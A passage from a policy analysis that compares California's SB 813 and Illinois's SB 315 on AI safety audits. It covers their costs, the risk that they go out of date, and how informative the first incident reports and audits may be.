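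That $400,000 figure also gives some idea of the cost. It is less than 0.1 percent of $500 million, the minimum yearly revenue for a large developer. Staff and lawyers would add to the cost, and auditing every release would cost more than investigating one incident. The expense still seems manageable for companies of this size, but it would seriously burden start-ups if legislators extended the duty to them.

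Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, also objects that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. This is less of a problem for SB 813 than for a law with fixed tests, because the state has to review its criteria regularly and the verifiers propose their own methods. Illinois avoids the problem by having the auditor apply whatever framework the developer currently has, but this also means a developer with a weak framework can pass.

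### What the first results could show

From 1 January 2027, California has to publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents and of whistleblower reports. If the first summary contained no incidents, that would be weak evidence that 2026 was a safe year and better evidence that the law's definition of an incident is too narrow, because the Hugging Face attack didn't meet it. A lack of whistleblower reports would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that employees had nothing to report, didn't know about the channel or were afraid to use it.

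The first Illinois audits will take longer, and useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or early 2029. SB 315 requires developers to hire an auditor each year from 2028 but sets no deadline for the report, and an auditor who started in January would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine. Illinois's own first report is due by 1 January 2029 and can recommend changes to any part of the Act, whereas California's yearly review covers only three definitions.

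The second round of audits should be more informative than the first. After an auditor reports that a developer tested its filter for ten days instead of the promised fourteen, the developer can test for longer next time or remove the promise from its framework. Either could produce a clean report in the second year, so readers would have to compare the two versions of the framework to find out which the developer did.
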